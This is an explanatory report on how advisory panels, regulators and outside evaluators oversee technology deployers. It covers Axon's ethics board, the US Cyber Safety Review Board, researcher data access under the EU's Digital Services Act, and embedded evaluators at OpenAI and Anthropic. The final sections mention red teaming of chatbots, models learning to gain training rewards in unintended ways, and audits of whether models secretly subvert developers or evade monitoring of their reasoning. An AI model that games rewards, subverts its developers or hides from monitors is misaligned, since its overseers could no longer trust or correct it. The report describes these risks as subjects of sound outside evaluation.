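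On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other places that might be attacked. The plan included a network of cameras streaming live video, which was not in the proposal the board had rejected. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that he told the Associated Press that the drones could save lives and that he wanted the idea to be part of the public debate on school safety.

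Smith could announce the plan because the board could only advise him. He may have believed that saving children's lives justified the drone's risks. But the urgency of the shootings was a poor reason to bypass the board, since Axon still had to develop the drone. Waiting a few weeks would have done little harm and given the members time to examine the new proposal.

Nine members explained their resignations on 6 June in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They said they had joined believing they could influence the company, and had seen that happen for a time, but had now "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Before the announcement, they had begged the company to hold back. *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans* (Henriquez, 2022) puts the board at 13 members, although the vote on the pilot implies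 12. The nine included the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, as well as Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Axon paused the drone project at almost the same time. But it had made no binding promise, and by September 2023 it had bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial in which about 50 officers wore Axon body cameras that compared passers-by with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The cameras did not alert officers to matches on the street, and staff examined the results later. Axon could fairly say that the technology had improved since 2019 and that a trial was the way to test it. Friedman objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review. Most of the board members who had given the original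 advice had left by then, so the board could not say whether its conditions had been met.

### A board that could investigate Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board examined major computer break-ins so that others could learn from them. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. Its members included officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and specialists from private companies. The board could publish findings and recommendations, but it could not fine anyone or issue a *subpoena*, a legal order to provide documents or testimony. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

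The department also influenced what the board studied. Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered several federal agencies through a supplier's software. DHS instead assigned it Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of free software. The board's next two inquiries covered the hacking group Lapsus$ and a break-in at Microsoft.

When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, a server issues a digital pass, or *token*, and signs it with a secret key. Other servers check the signature before letting the holder in. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for personal accounts. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business email service accepted tokens signed with that key. This let the hackers forge tokens and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Gina Raimondo,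 the US commerce secretary.

The board concluded in its April 2024 report that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticised the company's public statements. Microsoft had written in September 2023 that the hackers had probably found the key in data saved after a system crash. It later realised that it had no evidence of this, but did not correct its statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Outsiders who relied on Microsoft's public account would have been misled for six months.

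Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry even though the board could not compel it to. It then linked part of senior executives' pay to security, and its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem cited in the report. The US government was both a victim of the attack and a major customer, so Microsoft had much to lose by refusing. A company with fewer government contracts might have found it easier to refuse.

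### Dismissed during an inquiry

In late 2024 the board began investigating a more extensive campaign. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon, also linked to China, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechRadar's *‘You’re fired’* reported that they had also reached the systems authorities use for wiretaps.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that his memo gave the reasons as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and making national security the priority. Accounts differ on who lost their places on the Cyber Safety Review Board. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that all 15 members had gone, while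 Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the department had removed the non-government members.

The order covered every DHS committee, so it isn't evidence that anyone wanted to stop the telecom inquiry in particular. But the explanation fits this board badly, because investigating how a foreign power had entered the country's telephone networks was national security work. The department could have exempted the board until it finished the investigation.

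*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by a Columbia University computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's committees, predicted that new committees would tell DHS what it wanted to hear. In its memo dismissing the members, DHS said that future committees would focus solely on its mission and priorities, which gives some grounds for that fear, but it also invited former members to reapply.

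By late 2026 DHS did not appear to have appointed a new board or published a review of the telecom intrusions. The FBI and intelligence agencies can pursue the hackers, and Congress can hold hearings. But criminal investigators try to identify who broke in, and they often keep their evidence secret. The board's job was to explain publicly why the defences had failed, which is more useful to other companies that want to avoid the same mistakes.

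### Resignation as a last sanction

When a deployer ignores a panel, the members can resign and say why. Resignation is the only sanction that needs no legal power, but members can use it only once, and they lose whatever access and influence they had. It therefore makes sense to threaten resignation while the deployer can still change course.

Resignation works best when the deployer needs the members' reputations and many leave together. Axon had appointed respected critics of policing partly to reassure the public, and it lost most of them at once. But the effect of the resignations can't be separated from that of the wider outcry over armed drones in schools, because both came within days of the announcement. When David Parnas resigned alone from the missile-defence panel, it carried on, and his published essays had more effect than his resignation.

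Whittaker and Stoyanovich stayed on the New York panel to the end. Leaving might have drawn attention to the missing list earlier, but it would also have given city officials more freedom in writing the report. Stoyanovich then appeared in the city's press release about the new algorithms officer, acknowledging how difficult oversight would be. A deployer can benefit from a critic's presence even after refusing most of her requests, so it matters whether panel members can publish a dissent without leaving.

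### Terms to settle before joining

Experts have the most bargaining power before they join a panel, while the deployer still wants their names on it. A few written terms would have changed what happened in these cases, though none would have guaranteed that anyone followed the advice.

Who appoints and removes the members matters most when a panel is likely to embarrass its sponsor. New York's council could have chosen half of the task force, and Congress could have given the cyber board's members fixed terms and allowed their removal only for misconduct or neglect. Such limits do not always prevent dismissals. In 2025 Trump removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, despite a law that allows dismissal only on similar grounds. But breaking a law carries more political and legal risk than ending an appointment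 that the department can end at will.

A right to documents should start with a list of existing systems, because experts can't request the records of a system they have never heard of. Someone also has to enforce the right. In New York, the law could have let outside members appeal to the council when the city refused a request, and required the city to explain its refusal in writing. If a document contained trade secrets or personal data, a few members could have read it under a duty of confidentiality, so that the whole panel didn't have to go without the information.

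New York's law required the mayor to publish the task force's report within ten days of receiving it, but the task force had learned too little to publish anything specific. A right to add signed dissents would have helped its members more than this requirement did. The official report mentions disagreements only between "some members" and others, so readers cannot tell whether the outside experts were united against the officials. At Axon, by contrast, the published 8 to 4 vote showed that the company had gone against its own board.

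A duty to reply forces the recipient to accept each recommendation or give reasons for rejecting it. American law imposes this duty on the secretary of transportation, who must respond in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. The secretary can still say no, but the reasons are then on record, and if the same kind of accident happens again, Congress and the victims' families can see who rejected the warning. The duty has little effect if the recommendations are vague. New York's mayor could have accepted almost everything in the task force's report without changing how any agency used its software.

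### The case for panels that only advise

Deployers have a serious argument against stronger terms. People speak more openly to advisers they trust than to investigators who can force them to testify. An engineer may admit a mistake in a private meeting but say nothing once lawyers are present. Axon's board learned about the drone project more than a year before the public did, and the company might have kept its plans from members who could veto them. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of New York City, has also asked whether the new accountability office will work quickly enough for agencies and leave room to test low-risk tools.

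France's family benefits agency trusted its ethics committee enough to share its unflattering study of fraud scores, even though the committee included some of its opponents in court. The agency later had to answer for the results in court. Such trust is fragile, because a manager elsewhere might conclude that it is safer not to share such studies, or not to carry them out.

The argument is strongest against letting a panel veto decisions or publish everything it sees. It is much weaker against a fixed term of office or a duty to reply, since neither exposes anyone's confidential remarks. Subpoenas fall in between. If a board can use them only after a company has refused a voluntary request, companies that already cooperate have little reason to become less open, though their lawyers may still advise caution.

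An advisory panel also depends on the continued trust of the body that appoints it, which a change of leadership or an unwelcome finding can end. The US Cyber Safety Review Board could question Microsoft closely, but its members had no protection against removal by a new administration that didn't want them. Governments still favour advisory bodies, including the EU's and UN's new scientific panels on AI, because they are quick to set up and don't require officials to give up power. This makes them a reasonable way to get advice on a new subject, but a poor substitute for an audit when the deployer has something to hide.

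## Social media platforms and the EU's researcher access law

For years, social media companies shared only the data they chose with academics and could stop at any time, much as New York City did with its task force. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since given researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses. The right to publicly visible data took effect in 2023, and the right to apply for internal data followed in October 2025.

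### Facebook's partnership with academics

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic at Cambridge University had gathered the data through a personality quiz. The scandal gave Facebook a reason to seek respectable academic partners, but also its best argument for denying researchers access to its data.

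A month later Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced Social Science One, a partnership that would let academics use Facebook's data to study its effects on elections and democracy. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and Facebook gave up any right to approve results before publication. But nothing in the agreement could force Facebook to deliver the data, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw because so little had arrived.

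The main dataset, released in February 2020, covered about 38 million web addresses that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users had seen, clicked and shared each one. Facebook added random noise to protect individuals. Zaccour and colleagues later found that this technique distorts group totals fairly little.

A bigger problem than the noise was that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leaning the company had not been able to infer. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the dataset's figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most-viewed content. Facebook then admitted the omission, apologised and blamed a technical error.

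Suppose that 10% of the users with a known leaning saw a false story, but only 2% of the others did. If the two groups are the same size, the true figure is 6%, but the dataset, which omits the others, shows 10%. Researchers could not correct for this error as they can for a known amount of noise, because nobody had told them that users were missing. Collecting more of the same data would have repeated the error. There is no good evidence that Facebook left these users out on purpose, but the partnership gave academics no way to check.

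### Closed accounts and a lawsuit

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University tried to avoid this dependence. Volunteers installed the team's browser extension, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for targeting them. The researchers could then look for political advertisements missing from Facebook's public archive.

Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, and disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021, which also cut off their access to its official research tools. Facebook argued that the extension broke its ban on automated data collection and gathered information about people without their consent. It also cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook itself published.

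Two days later Samuel Levine, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. This rebutted the claim that the regulator had left Facebook no choice. But Levine did not order Facebook to restore the accounts, and the company could still invoke its terms of service. Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and campaigners, told the US government that companies had revoked the access of researchers who used tools of their own.

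Twitter had been much more open. In 2021 it introduced a service that let academics download posts in bulk through an *API*, a channel for one program to request data from another. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and it ended free access in February 2023, a few months before he renamed it X. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) puts the new price at $5,000 a month for two million posts. Commercial customers could buy the full stream for about $42,000 a month. Burnat and Davidson take such sales as a sign that the platforms restrict research for economic reasons rather than to protect privacy. The sales weaken the privacy argument but don't refute it, because a company might reasonably hold a customer to stricter terms than it could enforce against thousands of academics.

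In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the group had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically and had used someone else's login to a data service. It sought compensation for the loss of advertisers, but did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X's real aim was to punish the group for its speech. The ruling protected critics from this kind of lawsuit but did not give them a right to collect data.

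In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to see which public posts were spreading on its platforms Facebook and Instagram. Meta had opened a replacement, the Meta Content Library, nine months earlier, and correctly pointed out that CrowdTangle showed only reactions to a post, not how many people had seen it. But researchers have to apply for the new library through the University of Michigan and belong to a suitable institution, which excluded many of CrowdTangle's users. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, cites the loss of CrowdTangle and of X's free API as reasons outsiders may be unable to tell whether new protections for teenagers work.

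### Two rights in one article

Article 40 of the DSA applies to services that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use them each month. By the end of August 2026 there were 28 such services, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Article 40 contains two separate rights.

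| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Examples | posts, likes and shares | which users saw a post, results of tests on the algorithm |
| Who may apply | academics and researchers at non-profit groups | researchers at universities and similar bodies |
| Who decides | the platform | a national regulator |

Both rights cover only research into *systemic risks* in the EU. Under the law, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. Applicants for either kind of data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need.

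An application for internal data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher works out what data to request. Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data, but the Commission's detailed rules, which EUR-Lex publishes, say that a catalogue need not be complete and does not limit what researchers may ask for.
2. The researcher applies through an EU website. The application must explain why the study needs each kind of data and each time period, how the team will protect the data, and why public data would not do. The team must also promise to publish its results free of charge. A study of three platforms needs three applications.
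3. A *digital services coordinator*, the independent authority that each EU country appoints to apply the DSA, assesses the application. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country, but the one in the country where the platform has its European base decides. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days.
4. If the coordinator approves, the applicant becomes a *vetted researcher* for that project, and the coordinator sends the platform a *reasoned request* that sets a deadline for access. Under Irish law, as Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* sets it out, the platform must then provide the data.
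5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may object only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.
6. The researcher gets the data on the conditions set in the request, perhaps only on a secure computer system. The coordinator can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions, as Mondaq notes.

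The fifth step is the biggest change from the voluntary period. A platform can still object on trade secret grounds, but it can no longer end the dispute by closing a researcher's account, and it cannot object that the research might embarrass it.

### A rejected application

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how hard it is to reach that step. They and a colleague, working at two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, they applied for posts that TikTok's research tool had failed to deliver and for internal data such as the posts users had reported. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

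The application failed on five of seven conditions. The team had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in English or Irish, but this was easy to correct. More seriously, the regulator wanted better evidence of security and commercial independence, a fuller justification of the data and time periods, and a clearer account of what the team would publish. The researchers had followed the standards that had won them grants. They concluded that Article 40 is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

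They do not blame the regulator, and they applied before it published its guidance. Some strictness is reasonable after Cambridge Analytica. A regulator that gave academics private data without vetting them would be taking a large risk with other people's information.

The timetable is harder to defend for urgent subjects. Eighty working days are 16 weeks, and a dispute with the platform can add another month. A researcher who applied on the day a government called a snap election would probably not receive any data before the vote.

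### The fine against X

The Commission enforced the right to public data first. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

Republicans on a US House committee released the reasoning behind the X fine in January 2026, presenting it as evidence of European censorship. But Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the dispute over researcher access concerned public data, available to anyone who paid X $5,000 a month.

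X had approved only 4.7% of requests. It rejected applicants who could not prove that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. According to *Digital Services Act* (2026), an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission ruled that researchers need not prove this. It also ruled that more than two months is an undue delay, and that a platform's terms may not forbid eligible researchers to *scrape* public data (collect it automatically from web pages). Facebook and X had relied on such terms against the New York researchers and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

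X challenged the decision in the EU's courts, where the case was still pending in July 2026. Meanwhile, it promised to give eligible researchers free access, speed up its checks and change its terms on scraping. The Commission accepted this plan in July, although the national coordinators' joint board had called it insufficient in a non-binding opinion, mainly because of how X proposed to have its compliance audited. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit.

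Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that X may have offered the plan only to avoid daily penalties. He reports that none of the researchers' applications to X in a public tracker had led to direct access. Researchers who have had trouble are probably more likely to report to such a tracker, but the Commission's figure of 4.7% is not much higher. The outcomes of new applications will show whether X has changed.

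Researchers may also be able to sue. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International unlimited access to its public data until the end of June, so the group could study Hungary's April election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written from the winning side, says the ruling lets researchers sue in their own country. The group had lost an earlier case over a German election because it waited too long to go to court. One national ruling does not settle the law for the whole EU, and *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's summary updated in October 2026, still calls it unclear whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves.

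### Meta, TikTok and the first 49 applications

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. TikTok answered that relaxing its safeguards could conflict with EU data protection law. This concern is fair for private messages or deleted posts but weak for posts that anyone can already read.

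A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and the company can reply before any final decision. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (May 2026) lists the Commission's enforcement of public-data access. The list includes the fine against X and commitments accepted from the shopping site AliExpress, but no final decision against Meta or TikTok.

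The same announcement reported 49 applications for internal data by 19 May, seven months after the right took effect. Regulators were still assessing them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference on 16 September that none had yet succeeded. But twelve days earlier, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) had reported that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI-generated search summaries.

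Both accounts are second-hand, since Bruns was summarising someone else's lecture and Vermeulen and Lemoine mention AlgorithmWatch only in passing. According to both, almost nobody had obtained internal data by autumn 2026. At least one application had failed, and there is no reliable total for refusals. Such a low number of approvals is unsurprising in the first year of a demanding procedure, but it means nobody has yet tested the most valuable part of Article 40 against a platform that objects.

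### What the right leaves out

Researchers can use the law only to study systemic risks in the EU, which cover most of the questions that worry politicians. This excludes a linguist tracing how slang spreads or someone studying Facebook's effect on an election in Kenya, unless the work bears on a risk within the EU. Researchers outside the EU may apply under the same limit. A British team could use the law to study whether a safety measure protects French teenagers but would have no right to the equivalent data for British ones.

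Handling data securely costs money that the law does not provide. According to Bruns, applicants have to assess the risks to people's privacy and meet ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that universities working together need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak. Large universities can spread these costs over many projects, but a small department may decide that even a good research question isn't worth the expense.

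The confidentiality rules also make it harder to check the researchers' work. A contract may forbid a team from sharing its data with anyone, including journal reviewers. Readers would then have to take the team's analysis on trust, as with the Clipper review.

Researchers who gain access still rely on the platform to choose and prepare the data. Bruns reports that the data catalogues are superficial so far, so applicants have to guess what a company keeps. The DSA also doesn't define "data". According to the summary of Annabell (2026) in *Regulating a floating signifier*, companies interpret the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. A dataset can formally satisfy a reasoned request and still have a gap like the one in Facebook's dataset.

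At a meeting in Paris in November 2026, Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledged this problem and recommended comparing platforms' internal data with other sources, such as advertising archives and court documents, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. Giglietto found Facebook's error this way. The right to scrape public posts is valuable for such comparisons because scraped posts are one of the few sources that a company does not select for the researcher. However, they cannot reveal errors in data that is never public, such as the results of a company's own tests.

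A vetted researcher who proves that a recommendation algorithm harms children cannot order the company to change it. The Commission can do so after an investigation, and it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its fines under the DSA totalled €870 million by the end of August 2026, including €550 million against AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. These fines make the threat credible, but the Commission decides which findings to pursue. It did accept researchers' evidence in the X case, according to the netzpolitik.org article.

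### How far the law reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The additional duties, including data access for researchers, apply from January 2027.

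The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer from its model alone or search the web first. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law clearly covers the search function but does not clearly cover the ordinary chats that make up most of ChatGPT's use. They argue that chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. No court has ruled on this argument, but it is plausible because both functions share a model and a text box, and a user may not notice which one produced an answer.

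The right to public data does not fit chatbots well, because conversations with ChatGPT, unlike posts on X, are normally visible only to the person who had them. Researchers can already type in questions and read the answers. Article 40(12) might also permit them to do this automatically and on a large scale, which would give them part of the safe harbour that testers of AI models have requested from the companies.

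Internal data would be more revealing. A vetted researcher could request data on how often ChatGPT cites particular news sites, or the results of OpenAI's own tests of how it answers teenagers in distress. The law does not settle whether "data" includes the model's parameters or training material, and OpenAI would almost certainly object that these are trade secrets. Any request would also have to concern a systemic risk of the designated service, so Article 40 gives researchers no general right to inspect a model before its release. The EU's separate AI Act deals with the models themselves.

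Other chatbots remain outside these rules unless they reach 45 million users and the Commission designates them, or they are part of a service it has already designated, as Google's search summaries are. On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited comments for an evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The evaluation will consider which services the law covers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*. Researchers who want data on ordinary chats could get an answer sooner by applying in January.

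## Frontier AI companies and the evaluators they admit

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a claim to data about ChatGPT's search function, but it does not let them into the companies that build AI models. In 2024, outside testers mainly wanted these companies to stop punishing them for examining products already on sale. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to let assessors work among their staff. The argument by then was about what those assessors could see and publish.

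### Protection for uninvited testers

In March 2024 more than 300 researchers, journalists, lawyers and artists signed an open letter to AI companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. They asked for a safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith. Such testing often involves *red teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions types much the same words as a criminal would, and the companies' terms of service generally forbid this in either case.

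*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the letter, argued that these terms and how companies enforced them discouraged safety research. Some researchers feared losing their accounts, and others feared lawsuits. One of the paper's 23 authors, the film artist Reid Southen, had already lost access to Midjourney after showing that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. OpenAI, which *The New York Times* was suing for copyright infringement, had described the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT as "hacking", according to Kowatek's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. The newspaper was gathering evidence for its lawsuit, but an academic studying whether ChatGPT infringes copyright might have used the same prompts.

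The letter made two requests, which DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes in full. It asked companies to give legal protection to good-faith research that follows the established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. It also asked them to let independent reviewers decide which researchers get access, so that a company could not suspend testers who had kept to the rules or pick the assessors it preferred. The Knight First Amendment Institute had proposed a similar safe harbour for social media research in 2022, the year after Facebook closed the New York University team's accounts.

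Companies have since partly met these requests. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited testers who found ways around its models' safeguards, and OpenAI ran similar schemes for biological risks in 2025. But the companies chose who took part, so these schemes did not meet the second request. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments and developers to create safe harbours. They wanted the protection to depend on following good practice, so that nobody could escape liability for real harm by calling it research.

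Even with a generous safe harbour, these testers would have had only black-box access to products on sale. They could not have used that access to find out what a company's unreleased models were doing, or whether its staff followed the company's own safety rules.

### From short visits to a desk in the office

Until recently, invited assessors mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) still presented such work largely as a way to confirm or add to the company's own safety evidence.

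METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gradually obtained more access. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it could draw on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Around the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks of using AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

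These reviews still depended on the company to supply the right material, though assessors who stay longer have more chances to notice that something is missing. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI first planned to give them two days on site. They got six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data.

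On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff, and to let them publish their main findings "without editorial control". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would do so. Critics have since insisted that Altman honour the phrase "employee-like access".

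### The dispute over publication

A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The report, which The Indian Express carried, relied on two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. They said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but that Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators by 8 October.

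The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure is common for consultants, but it would be burdensome in a field with few qualified assessors. It would also make companies harder to compare, since no evaluator could see two of them from the inside at once.

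Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods and conclusions and chose what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

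OpenAI's answer leaves out the hardest part of the problem. A company that cannot change a conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence for it, and the information it considers a trade secret is often what an assessor needs to judge a risk. For example, how a company rewards a model during training may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model cheats.

Meanwhile, the evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access. Unlike the opponents of India's electoral roll revision, the signatories included people the companies wanted to work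 with, which gave them some bargaining power.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. The account in CNA, also from Reuters, describes three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
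3. Those in the top tier have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. It gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

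Published accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture (a model's basic design). According to CNA's fuller report, METR cannot see this material at all. According to CNA's earlier *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News, Anthropic can redact it from METR's reports. The difference matters most for architecture, because a model's design can affect whether people can follow its reasoning. If METR sees the architecture but cannot describe it, METR can still take it into account.

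SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needed permission to publish the result. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic was still working out terms with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

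### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It gave each one a different task. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for *subversion* (secretly working against their developers), that models do not attempt it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three. Because OpenAI has given Apollo definite statements to check, this is the closest of the four arrangements to an audit in the strict sense.

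METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run so far. In this kind of training, a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks and may learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. METR can examine saved versions of the model and records of what it did, and can choose its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI had agreed only in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents.

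Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether the tests that OpenAI runs on models after training are good enough and broad enough. A second stage of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will publish some findings, but it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well improve safety, though it is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

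### The terms side by side

METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI have the most published detail. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports several conditions that Mowshowitz doesn't quote.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people |
| Duration | no end date reported | four months |
| Subject | risks, incidents and safety practices generally | four claims about subversion |
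| Internal material | roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | code, training data and model versions, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| Grounds for withholding | customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | security, intellectual property, technical difficulty |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR | OpenAI selects the employees |
| Redactions | narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |

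The two teams are the same size, but Anthropic's terms are broader. METR can follow an unexpected lead from one part of the company to another, while Apollo would have to show that the lead fell under an agreed question. OpenAI also has much wider grounds for withholding information, because almost anything inside an AI company could count as intellectual property, whereas few documents contain customer data or legal advice.

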